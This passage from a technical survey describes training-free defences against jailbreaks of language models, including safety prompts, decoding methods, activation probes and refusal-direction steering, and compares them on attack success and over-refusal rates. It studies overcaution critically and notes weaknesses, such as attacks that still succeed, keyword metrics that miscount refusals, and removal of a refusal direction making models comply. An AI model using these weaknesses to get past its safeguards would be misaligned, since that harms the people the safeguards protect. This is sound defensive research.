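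2. **A response instruction.** If the model detects any harmful element, it must reply "I cannot assist with this request because" and give a specific reason. If the request is completely safe, it must help.
3. **The user's request.** This comes last, under a label that presents it as the request to analyse.

The added text is about 100 words long. The model doesn't have to write out its judgement, so a reply can begin with the refusal or the answer. Any judgement therefore has to happen while the model processes the prompt. Placing the instructions first makes this possible, because the activations at each token can depend on all earlier tokens.

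Ding and colleagues tested SAGE and the five earlier defences on three small open models, using seven attack methods. The table gives the average keyword attack success rate, with the average harm score (on a scale of 1 to 5) in brackets.

| Defence | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% (4.01) | 67% (3.68) | 57% (3.20) |
| Self-Reminder | 50% (3.06) | 43% (2.24) | 25% (1.77) |
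| Sample refusals | 66% (3.67) | 50% (2.53) | 11% (1.71) |
| Goal prioritisation | 16% (1.45) | 5% (1.17) | 22% (1.33) |
| Intention analysis | 49% (2.63) | 41% (2.27) | 23% (1.89) |
| Self-examination | 25% (1.67) | 29% (2.10) | 7% (1.18) |
| SAGE | 5% (1.28) | 1% (1.08) | 1% (1.06) |

SAGE had the lowest attack success rate and the lowest harm score on every model. The keyword measure somewhat favours SAGE, because the response instruction requires a phrase that the keyword search counts as a refusal. But the harm scores don't depend on that phrase, and they also fell almost to the minimum.

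The clearest exception is an attack on Gemma that uses a collection of ready-made templates and still succeeded 18% of the time. The real figure was probably higher, since the average harm score was 2.74. If 18% of the replies had scored 5 and the rest 1, the average would have been only 1.72. More than 40% of the replies must have scored above 1, including many that the keyword search counted as refusals. The search's list of refusal phrases includes "As an" and "I understand your", which can easily appear in a reply that goes on to help.

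The comparison is also unfair to intention analysis, because Ding and colleagues ran it as one call instead of the original two. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions against six attacks. The average attack success rate was 12.4% with one call and 5.9% with two on Llama-3.1-8B, and 16.6% and 8.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. The original method would probably have done better in the table, though it requires a second call.

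### Which parts of SAGE matter

Ding and colleagues tested whether SAGE needs both instructions by removing them one at a time and repeating two of the attacks. On Gemma, the attacks' success rate was 98% without a defence and 0% with the full prompt. It rose to 84% without the judging instruction and 87% without the response instruction.

The harm scores show a difference that isn't visible in the success rates. Gemma's average harm score was 4.45 with no defence, 3.58 with the judging instruction removed, and 2.05 with the response instruction removed. In the last case, Gemma rarely used a refusal phrase, but its replies were much less harmful. Asking for a judgement therefore had some effect even when the prompt didn't link the verdict to a refusal, and the keyword rate overstates the loss of protection.

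The more important instruction differed between models. Qwen's success rate rose to 28% without the judging instruction and 58% without the response instruction, while Llama's rose to 35% and 15%, respectively. The exact wording mattered less, as two versions of the prompt that GPT-4o rephrased kept the success rate between 0% and 4% on all three models.

SAGE's advantage over older prompts shrinks on stronger models. It reduced the average success rate of two attacks from 97% to 0% on GPT-4o-mini, from 85% to 0% on GPT-4o and from 13% to 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Goal prioritisation did almost as well, with rates of 1%, 0% and 0%. Several ways of telling a model to put safety first seem to work against these attacks once the model follows instructions reliably.

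### Time and lost performance

Ding and colleagues timed the defences on 100 requests, half of them harmful. SAGE took an average of 7.0 seconds per request on Gemma, 4.0 on Qwen and 5.6 on Llama. Self-Reminder took 17.3, 7.6 and 13.1 seconds, although it adds less text. Self-examination took 27.1, 12.5 and 14.4 seconds, partly because it has to wait for a complete answer.

These times depend heavily on the length of the replies. Refusals are short, so a defence that refuses more requests looks faster. The comparison also includes no times for undefended models, so it ranks the defences but doesn't show how much time SAGE adds to an ordinary request.

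SAGE had little effect on scores in ordinary tests of ability. Qwen's score went from 72% to 71% on MMLU and stayed at 93% on GSM8K. Goal prioritisation reduced Qwen's MMLU score to 61%, and self-examination reduced it to 66%. Ding and colleagues suggest that these two defences mistake some harmless questions for harmful ones.

On open-ended questions, a judge model rated Qwen's answers 4.77 out of 5 for helpfulness without a defence, 4.51 with SAGE and 3.91 with goal prioritisation. Sample refusals lowered the rating most on GPT-4o, from 4.95 to 3.21. Wei and colleagues had presented that method as harmless to ordinary performance, so results from one model may not carry over to another.

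None of these tests was designed to measure over-refusal. A model can keep its score on school maths and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. SAGE's response instruction might cause over-refusal, because the model must refuse if it detects "any harmful elements" and help only if the request is "completely safe". The instruction doesn't cover requests in between, such as a moderator's request to classify a threatening message.

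### Guidelines that the model writes for itself

The prompts so far are fixed, and whoever writes them has to anticipate how people will disguise harmful requests. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, had the model write its own guideline from a small set of labelled harmful and harmless examples. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model generates more prompts like the examples and keeps those whose label it confirms in repeated checks.
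2. It drafts a guideline for telling the two groups apart by what the user wants to do, ignoring the wording of particular examples.
3. It applies the guideline to 200 of the generated prompts. It then receives up to eight harmful prompts that it failed to refuse and eight harmless ones that it wrongly refused, and rewrites the guideline. This happens four times.
4. It scores all five versions on a separate set of prompts. The winner has the highest average of two rates, refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones.

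The operator then puts the winning guideline in the prompt. No weights change at this stage, but the method needs labelled examples and many calls to the model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues later fine-tuned models to behave the same way without the guideline, but that is ordinary training and the results below don't include it.

The table compares the guideline with two fixed texts on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes adversarially worded prompts, both harmful and harmless. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe reply, followed by the share of harmless prompts that were refused.

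| Text in the prompt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% / 3.3% | 51.4% / 3.3% | 47.6% / 3.8% |
| Short safety reminder | 28.1% / 6.7% | 14.3% / 3.8% | 12.9% / 6.7% |
| OpenAI's usage policies | 23.8% / 4.3% | 16.4% / 4.3% | 10.0% / 4.3% |
| The model's own guideline | 37.6% / 7.1% | 4.3% / 3.8% | 7.6% / 3.8% |

The two larger models did best with their own guidelines, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The 4B model did better with either fixed text than with its own guideline, partly because that guideline treated a clearly fictional setting as a reason to answer. The 8B model's guideline included an instruction to refuse requests to exploit systems "even in a fictional context". When the 4B model used the 8B model's guideline, its combined score for safety and avoiding over-refusal rose from 77.6% to 92.8%.

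Across the three sizes, larger models were better at following a given guideline, but the 8B model wrote better guidelines than the 14B model. Writing a good guideline and following one are therefore separate abilities, and an operator could have one model write the guideline and another follow it.

The comparison with fixed texts favors the guidelines, because their examples came from the same collection as the test prompts, while the fixed texts were not adapted to it. The results show that a model can adapt to a kind of disguise after seeing some examples, which is useful when a new kind appears. They are weaker evidence of how the model handles disguises that the examples don't cover.

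### Where prompting fails

Any instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it. The early results on Vicuna showed this, and Song, Xie and Yin later found that SAGE was weak on uncensored models. The user's text can also interfere with the defence, because both reach the model in the same prompt. Chen and colleagues found that intention analysis was less reliable when the user's text included an instruction to disregard earlier ones. In the two-call version, the first call sometimes produced harmful text even though the final reply was a refusal, so operators need to keep that text from the user.

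The added text also makes every call longer, including the harmless requests that make up most ordinary use. SAGE's 100 words are few compared with a long document but could be several times the length of a short question. Goal prioritisation adds examples and written thoughts, and a guideline the model writes itself can run to 3,072 tokens.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared many defences and found that self-examination often caused high refusal rates on safe prompts. The effects of goal prioritisation and Self-Reminder varied widely between models and datasets, while sample refusals usually gave a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. Operators therefore need to retest a defence before using it on another model.

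*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a safety prompt on three OpenAI models, all newer than those in the SAGE experiments. The harmful requests became apparent only when the model combined information from different parts of a long text. The safety prompt told the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. The paper also measured over-refusal, using a separate set of 100 harmless but sensitive questions.

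A rise in refusals can mean that a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or simply that it refuses more readily. Signal detection theory separates the two. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests handled safely, $F$ the share of harmless ones refused, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

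A higher $d'$ means the model better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower $c$ means it refuses more readily. The last two columns of the table are calculations from the published rates. They are approximate because the harmful and harmless requests came from different tests and a safe reply isn't always a refusal.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
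|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% | 2.1 → 3.1 | 0.6 → −0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% | 1.0 → 2.8 | 1.3 → 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% | 2.8 → 3.4 | 0.6 → −0.6 |

The prompt made all three models safer, but in different ways. GPT-4.1 mainly became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and it refused slightly fewer harmless questions. GPT-5.2 mainly became more likely to refuse in general. It already handled most of the harmful requests safely, so there was less room to improve, and the prompt raised its over-refusal rate almost sixfold.

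*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses. GPT-5.2's result fits this finding, while GPT-4.1's is an exception. The paper's prompts range from a vague request to be "safety-first" to explicit rules with a fallback. The fallback is an instruction to carry out safe tasks that involve harmful content, such as translating or classifying it, and to ask a question when the user's intent is unclear. SAGE has the model choose between refusing and helping, without the option of asking a question.

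## Changing how the next token is chosen

A defence can also act without changing the model's weights during decoding, when software turns logits into tokens. It can raise the logits of tokens that open a refusal, discard a bad start and try again, or stop an answer partway.

### Why the opening words matter

Refusals tend to start with one of a few fixed phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the chat models Llama 2 and Gemma. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

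They then tested whether the opening alone could make a model safe, using the base versions of both models. Base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For base Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model learns from ordinary text that a sentence which starts by declining rarely goes on to comply, so it can finish a refusal without safety training.

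Safety training can therefore succeed by changing only the opening, and this seems to be mostly what it does. Qi and colleagues compared each aligned model with its base version at every position $k$ of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_k = \sum_v p^{\text{aligned}}_k(v)\,\log\frac{p^{\text{aligned}}_k(v)}{p^{\text{base}}_k(v)}$$

where $p_k(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ given the request and the answer so far. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

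Once an aligned model's reply has begun harmfully, the model will usually continue it, because training rarely teaches it to stop partway. People who write fine-tuning examples almost never write a reply that starts with harmful instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful continuation, so it has almost no penalties to learn from.

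*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this weakness as established. It trains the model to write an assessment before it decides, which moves the effect of training from the refusal phrase to the assessment. A defence that needs no training can use the same weakness by correcting the first few tokens, since the rest of the reply tends to follow them.

### Subtracting the logits of a reversed prompt

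Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, use the model's own tendency to cause harm as something to subtract. Their method, ROSE, runs the model twice for every token. The first run has the normal system prompt $s$, which asks for helpful and safe replies. The second has a reversed prompt $\hat{s}$, which describes an unhelpful, disrespectful and dishonest assistant. ROSE then combines the two logits for each token $i$:

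$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i(s) - \alpha\, z_i(\hat{s})$$

Here α sets how much of the second run to subtract. The table shows the calculation for an invented case with two possible tokens and α = 0.5.

| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits under the normal prompt | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| Logits under the reversed prompt | 4 | 0 | 2% |
| Normal logits minus half the reversed ones | 0 | 1 | 73% |

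"Sure" loses two points because the reversed prompt favours it strongly, and "Sorry" loses none.

The formula has a side effect on harmless requests. If both prompts give the same logits, subtracting half of them leaves half. A gap of 4 between "Sure" and "Sorry" shrinks to 2, and the probability of "Sure" falls from 98% to 88%. This makes no difference if the software always picks the top token, as it did in the ROSE experiments, but it makes replies more random if the software samples. With α above 1, the order of the tokens would reverse, which is consistent with the drop in performance at α = 1.1. The defaults are 0.5 for written replies and 0.7 for classification tests.

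ROSE raised safety scores by up to 14 points on Alpaca, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions. On CValues, a safety classification test, it raised Alpaca-7B's accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, but Qwen-chat-7B, which had been trained with RLHF, improved only from 89.2% to 89.3%. InternLM-chat-7B, also trained with RLHF, gained 3.7 points on the Chinese version of a second test, so ROSE can still help a model that has already been aligned. Scores on MMLU barely changed.

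On CValues, most of the gain came from contrasting the safety prompt with any run that lacked it, rather than from the reversed prompt specifically. Alpaca-7B still reached 71.7% when Zhong and colleagues replaced the reversed prompt with nonsense about juggling marshmallows, and 71.4% when they used no system prompt in the second run. On SafetyBench, the reversed prompt helped slightly, the nonsense prompt gave no improvement, and using no system prompt in the second run lowered accuracy.

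The second run roughly doubles the computation for each token. *TERM* (2026) includes both ROSE and Self-CD among the defences it compares. Self-CD contrasts replies with and without a safety emphasis to reduce over-refusal. The same arithmetic can make a model refuse more or less, depending on which run is subtracted.

Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, amplify an instruction instead of suppressing its opposite. If $P_1$ is the model's distribution over next tokens without the instruction and $P_2$ the distribution with it, the new scores are

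$$\log P = \log P_2 + k\,a\,(\log P_2 - \log P_1)$$

where $k$ is a fixed strength and $a$ depends on the request. If the instruction makes no difference, the bracket is zero and the scores stay as they were, so SDA avoids the flattening that ROSE causes. To set $a$, GPT-4.1 rates a trial answer from 0 to 100. A perfect score makes $a$ zero, and a score of 50 makes it 0.46.

The safety gains were modest and uneven. GPT-4.1 compared the harmlessness of eight models' answers with and without SDA on two sets of prompts. SDA's wins exceeded its losses by an average of 13 percentage points on one set and 10 on the other, but individual results ranged from −9 to +25. SDA also uses GPT-4.1, so it may partly have adapted answers to that model's preferences. The method needs no training, but it needs a trial answer, a call to a stronger model and two runs per token.

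### Rewinding a partial answer

A reply can start acceptably and become harmful later, which a correction to the first word won't prevent. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, had the model score its answer while writing it and go back when the score was poor. The method works as a search:

1. The model proposes several short continuations of the text so far.
2. The software selects one, and the model answers a multiple-choice question about whether the text is harmful. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. The model answers twice with the options swapped, in case it favours one label, and the software averages the scores.
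3. The software credits this score to every piece of text that led to the continuation. It then returns to the starting point and explores again.
4. When the most explored continuation scores well enough, or the search reaches its limit, the software adds that continuation to the reply and starts on the next piece.

To choose what to explore, the software picks the continuation with the highest value of

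$$v + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $v$ is the continuation's average score so far, $p$ its probability under the model, $n$ the number of times the search has visited it, and $N$ the number of visits to all the candidates together. The constant $c$, set to 2, rewards exploration. Suppose the model gives "Sure, here" a probability of 0.8 and "That would" a probability of 0.2, and the search has tried only "Sure, here", which scored −1. Its value is now −1 + 2 × 0.8 × ½ = −0.2, while the untried alternative has 0 + 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. The search therefore turns to "That would", although the model thought it four times less likely.

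On base LLaMA-30B, RAIN raised the share of harmless replies to sensitive questions from 82% to 97%, as judged by GPT-4. Much of this gain came from the search itself. When the model wrote 500 complete answers and picked the one it rated best, the share was 88%.

Small models gained less because they couldn't judge whether their own text was harmful. LLaMA-7B was right 52% of the time, close to chance, and its share of harmless replies rose only from 64% to 69%. Accuracy was 81% for the 30B model and 98% for Llama 2 70B. When the researchers used an automated attack on Vicuna, RAIN cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 19% on the 33B version, but only from 86% to 72% on the 7B version.

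RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary decoding on the larger models. It also used a separate pretrained network to recognise continuations with similar meanings, so that one score could inform several candidates. Li and colleagues suggested using RAIN to generate training data instead, which would move the extra computation to a single round of fine-tuning, but the method would then require training.

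### Consulting a safer copy for two tokens

When a jailbreak prompt succeeds, refusal words often remain among the most likely first tokens. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give an example from Vicuna where "Sure" dominates but "I", "Sorry" and "As" are still near the top. Their method, a borderline case of training-free defence, uses a second model to raise the probability of such words.

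The second model is a copy of the first with extra safety training. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, had the original model answer them, kept the replies that GPT-4 judged to be proper refusals, and fine-tuned the copy on those. For each of the first two tokens of a reply, the software takes the candidates that rank highly in both models and gives each token $x$ the score

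$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability and $p'$ the copy's. It then rescales the scores to add up to 1. With the default α of 3, the copy needs to differ only moderately. If the original model gives "Sure" 80% and "Sorry" 20%, and the copy gives them 60% and 40%, the result is 20% and 80%. After the second token, the original model continues alone.

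On Vicuna, the success rates of six attacks fell from between 40% and 100% to between 0% and 9%. Each token took an average of 7% longer to generate on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2. Vicuna's score on a test of helpfulness fell from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10, and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Using the copy throughout the reply would have taken longer and, the researchers expected, made answers to ordinary requests overcautious.

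However, stopping after two tokens let the model refuse and then agree to help in 31 of 250 replies, or about 12%. A keyword search counts such a reply as safe, so the harm scores are the better measure here. These also fell sharply on Vicuna, to between 1.08 and 1.44 out of 5.

The benefit is hard to see where an aligned model already does well. In a comparison of defences in *SoK* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.5% of harmful requests and refused 8% of harmless ones without a defence. With SafeDecoding, it answered 4.5% of harmful requests and refused 6.4% of harmless ones. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) reports that such methods often need manual tuning and behave inconsistently on borderline requests. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that decoding defences commonly depend on helper models, and instead reads the model's own activations while it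 writes.

### Reopening the assistant's turn

The template markers before each reply signal the start of the assistant's turn, and safety training repeatedly pairs them with the decision to refuse. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that reinserting these markers mid-answer makes the model decide again whether to refuse.

In the simplest version, the software pauses the answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It adds the markers to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens, as if starting a reply. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and ends the answer. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and continues the original answer. This version needs no training and doesn't instruct the model to check for harm.

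The second decision can differ from the first because the markers now follow the text that the model has written, where the harm is plainer, as well as the prompt, which may disguise the request. Zhang and colleagues saw this in Llama-3.1-8B. Right after the prompt, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. As the answers grew longer, the activations at reinserted markers separated into two groups, while those at the latest word of the answer became more mixed. Any of the markers, or even the word "assistant" alone, gave a clearer signal than a line break.

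This fits the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that activations at the last marker track whether a model will refuse. It also suggests why a model can keep writing harmful text that it would refuse to start. The information is available, but training hasn't taught the model to use it at an ordinary word in the middle of a sentence.

A second version uses a linear probe to read the activations at the reinserted markers, without waiting for a trial reply, and stops the answer if the probe detects harm. The probe has to be fitted first, on 600,000 activations from 30,000 labelled conversations.

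To test both versions, the researchers started each reply with 500 tokens of harmful text and checked whether the model then refused. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B on four sets of harmful requests, along with the share of safe XSTest prompts that each method flagged.

| Method | Refused after 500 harmful tokens | Safe XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 1.3% | 14.0% |
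| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95% to 99.2% | 20.6% |
| Reinserted markers with a trial reply | 79.2% to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Reinserted markers with a probe | 99.7% to 100% | 0.4% |

For the defences, the last column counts how often a check raised an alarm, whereas the 14% in the first row is how often Gemma itself refused. The checks can only stop an answer, so a user of the defended model would still get Gemma's refusals.

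The training-free version is limited by the model's existing alignment. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in fewer than 25% of cases after 100 harmful tokens, but with the markers restored it refused in over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. On a small distilled DeepSeek model, the trial replies worked less well, but the probe still detected almost all harmful text, so the model's activations evidently differed on harmful text even when it failed to refuse.

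Jailbreak prompts gave similar results. With a check every 25 tokens, the probe version cut the average success rate of four attacks on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. However, an attack counted as stopped if any check raised an alarm, so the user could already have received some harmful text. After 1,000 steps of further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the probe still caught over 99% of 100-token harmful starts, whereas a version of Gemma trained to refuse mid-answer dropped from 90% to 10% after 50 steps.

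A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, roughly the time needed to write one extra token, however long the answer is. Trial replies of 20 tokens increase the number of tokens written by up to 20% if the software checks every 100 tokens, and by up to 80% if it checks every 25. Both versions work only while the operator controls the software that runs the model, since anyone else running it could leave the checks out.

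### Matching the response to the risk

AISA, published in February 2026, assesses the request once, before the reply begins, and uses the result to set how strongly to favour a refusal. Song and colleagues had observed that even an uncensored fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B gave little or no help in over 45% of its replies to harmful requests. They took this to mean that some recognition of harm survives the fine-tuning, and looked for where it is easiest to detect.

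The AISA study trained linear probes at 15 points in every layer. Accuracy varied most among the probes on individual attention heads' outputs. Their average accuracy was the lowest of any location, but the best heads gave the highest accuracy. The heads' probes disagree while the model reads a harmful prompt but converge at the template markers just before the reply, so AISA reads the activations at the last marker.

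Each head's probe turns the activation $a_j$ into an estimated probability that the request is harmful. AISA averages the estimates of the 16 best probes into a risk score:

$$q = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}\sigma(w_j \cdot a_j + b_j)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the fitted weights and offset of probe $j$. Adding more heads doesn't help aligned models much and makes the score worse on uncensored ones.

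The score then selects one of three responses:

- **Up to 0.4:** the software leaves the logits alone, and the model replies as usual.
- **Between 0.4 and 0.85:** the software moves the logits towards those of a set refusal sentence, by an amount that grows with the score.
- **From 0.85:** the software forces the refusal sentence and ends the reply.

In the middle range, the new logits are $z + \lambda(q)(c - z)$, where $c$ holds scores that favour the refusal sentence and $\lambda$ rises with $q$. Suppose "Sure" has a logit of 2 and "Sorry" a logit of 1, their refusal scores are 0 and 4, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The logits become 1 and 2.5, and the probability of "Sorry" rises from 27% to 82%. This is meant to produce a cautious or partial answer when the intent is unclear, and a flat refusal only in clear cases.

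The probes are trained on about 8,400 prompts, half of them harmful, and another 2,800 are used to choose heads and thresholds. The mixture of prompts matters more than the number, since probes trained on a commercial collection more than twice as large did worse.

#### How well the probes detect harm

Across 13 test sets, the probes on Llama-3.1-8B were right 91.9% of the time on average, almost the same as GPT-5 mini at 92.0%. But five of those sets came from the same sources as the training data, and one of the five combined the other four. On the eight independent sets, AISA averaged 93.1% and GPT-5 mini averaged 94.0%. That is still a strong result for a few small classifiers that reuse calculations the model makes anyway. AISA's weakest result was 72.2%, on test prompts from the commercial collection, where GPT-5 mini scored 79.9%.

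Song and colleagues also compared the probes' weights across versions of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from a safety-tuned one to one fine-tuned on illicit material. Each head's output has 128 dimensions, where the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.088. A similarity above 0.265, three standard deviations, is therefore unlikely to be chance. Many pairs exceeded this threshold, and the researchers conclude that the models share an awareness of harm that dates from pretraining. The result suggests that the models keep similar internal features after fine-tuning. But all the probes were trained on the same prompts, so their weights would also be similar if they detected the prompts' phrasing instead of harm, a known weakness of probes.

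#### Harm scores on uncensored models

The main test of the full method used models with weak or no alignment. The table gives average harm scores for an uncensored Mistral-7B, from 1 (no help with the harmful request) to 5 (full help). The mixed set draws on the same sources as the probes' training data, and the other three sets are independent.

| Defence | Mixed set | WildGuardTest | AdvBench | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
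|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.66 | 2.60 | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| SAGE | 2.47 | 2.40 | 2.75 | 2.91 |
| Sample refusals | 2.26 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| AISA | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| Standard aligned Mistral-7B instead | 2.45 | 2.15 | 1.66 | 1.21 |

AISA had the lowest score on three of the four sets. SAGE helped little, probably because it needs the model to act on its own judgement, and an uncensored model has learned not to refuse. AISA doesn't depend on that step because the software imposes the refusal. Sample refusals did better than AISA on the unsafe XSTest prompts, which are undisguised requests.

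AISA's effect varied between models. On an uncensored Llama 2 7B, it lowered the score on the mixed set from 2.51 to 1.99, but the standard aligned version scored 1.23, so AISA did not match standard alignment there. On a third model, the score fell from 2.58 to 1.59. One table labels this model as the Llama fine-tuned on illicit material, but another gives the same AISA scores for the uncensored Llama, so it is unclear which model the figures describe.

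The attacks in these tests included role-play, ciphers and low-resource languages. The researchers left out suffixes found by gradient-based optimisation because they considered them compute-intensive and fragile.

#### The price of a lower threshold

On the standard Llama-3.1-8B, the thresholds control a direct trade-off between harm and false refusals. The table shows harm scores on the mixed set and false refusals on two sets of harmless requests that look suspicious.

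| Thresholds | Harm score | XSTest refusals, of 250 | OKTest refusals, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.85 (default) | 1.30 | 14 | 62 |
| 0.15 and 0.85 (stricter) | 1.12 | 47 | 95 |
| Single cut-off at 0.5 | 1.24 | 23 | 88 |

Lowering the first threshold to 0.15 more than tripled false refusals on XSTest, from 5.6% to 18.8%, and reduced harm slightly. Compared with a single cut-off that refuses outright above 0.5, the default's middle range slightly raised the harm score but reduced false refusals on both sets. AISA caused no measurable loss in performance on tests without suspicious wording. Llama's accuracy stayed at 82.8% on GSM8K and 71.4% on MMLU.

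Even with the default thresholds, the model refused about a fifth of the OKTest requests. Detection errors don't explain most of these refusals, because the probes classified 99% of that set correctly. Some requests may have scored just above 0.4, and the aligned model may have refused others by itself. The uncensored Llama with the same defence refused 33, about half as many, which suggests the model's own training is part of the cause.

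AISA sets its risk score before the first word of the answer, so it adds very little delay but can't respond to harm that becomes visible only later in the answer. If a harmful request is disguised well enough to score below 0.4, the model answers it normally from start to finish. Any-Depth Alignment could still catch the request partway through the answer, but this requires repeated checks, and the user may already have seen a few harmful sentences.

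## Adding a refusal direction to the activations

Steering adds a vector to the activations partway through the network, whereas decoding methods correct a reply after the model has calculated its logits. Steering does not change the weights or lengthen the prompt, and it adds negligible computation. In its basic form, however, it pushes the model towards refusing every request, including harmless ones.

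### Computing the direction

The standard method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. It needs a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $S$ of harmless ones. They used 128 requests of each kind, plus 32 of each for validation.

1. Run the model on every request and record the activations in every layer at the template tokens before the reply.
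2. For each combination of layer and token position, average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. This gives a candidate direction $r$.
3. Test the candidates on the validation requests. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 of them. Keep the one that controls refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.
4. When the model is in use, add $r$ at the layer it came from, at every token position.

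In symbols, if $x(t)$ is the activation for request $t$ at the chosen layer and position,

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} x(t), \qquad x' = x + \alpha r$$

Reading the activations at the user's last token instead would give the harmfulness direction.

The layer has to be deep enough for the model to have distinguished harmful from harmless requests. *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows, by plotting the activations, that the two are still mixed together in layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B. But adding a vector too late can make the text incoherent. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tested four layers of Gemma-2-9B, and the output stayed coherent at every strength only at layer 20, the earliest of the four. At layer 31, a strength of 1.5 made all of the output degenerate.

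Arditi and colleagues added $r$ at its full length, so α was 1 and each activation moved by the distance between the two groups' averages. Many later studies scale $r$ to length 1 and find α by trial. The right α depends on the size of the model's activations, so a value that overwhelms one model may barely affect another.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding $r$ made the models refuse ordinary instructions, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B with $r$ added declined because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". This shows that $r$ controls refusal, but not that adding it makes a model better at choosing what to refuse, because every refusal that adding $r$ caused here was a mistake from the user's point of view.

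### The cost in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two coordinates instead of several thousand. The harmful requests average (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1). Subtracting gives (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to a length of 1. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 2. The table uses α = 1 and shows two requests that the model currently answers.

| Request | Activation before | Activation after | Reply after steering |
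|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful request | (1.2, 2) | (2.2, 2) | Refusal |
| Harmless request | (1.3, 0.5) | (2.3, 0.5) | Refusal |

Steering fixes one error and creates another, and no other value of α would do better. The harmful request needs an α above 0.8 to cross the line, but the harmless one crosses at 0.7. If $\hat r$ is the direction with length 1, the position of any activation along it changes by the same amount:

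$$(x + \alpha \hat r)\cdot \hat r = x \cdot \hat r + \alpha$$

Adding α to every request's score is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 2 to 2 − α. The order of the requests stays the same, so the AUC does too. In signal detection terms, $c$ falls and $d'$ doesn't change.

These two requests do differ in their second coordinate (2 and 0.5), but basic steering doesn't use it. Conditional steering, covered in the next section, uses such information to select which requests to steer.

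### Eleven directions, tested on 200 prompts

A real model has many more dimensions, and its later layers don't apply a simple threshold, so the downside has to be measured. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues measured it for 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026). Six came from requests that models decline on safety or policy grounds, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four came from requests that are incomplete, impossible to settle, beyond the model's abilities, or based on treating the model as a person. The last came from XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark.

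Each direction was computed from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees). Small samples don't explain the differences. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95, and using up to 128 prompts changed the steering results on Gemma by no more than 4 percentage points.

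The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model had refused half of each group and answered the other half.

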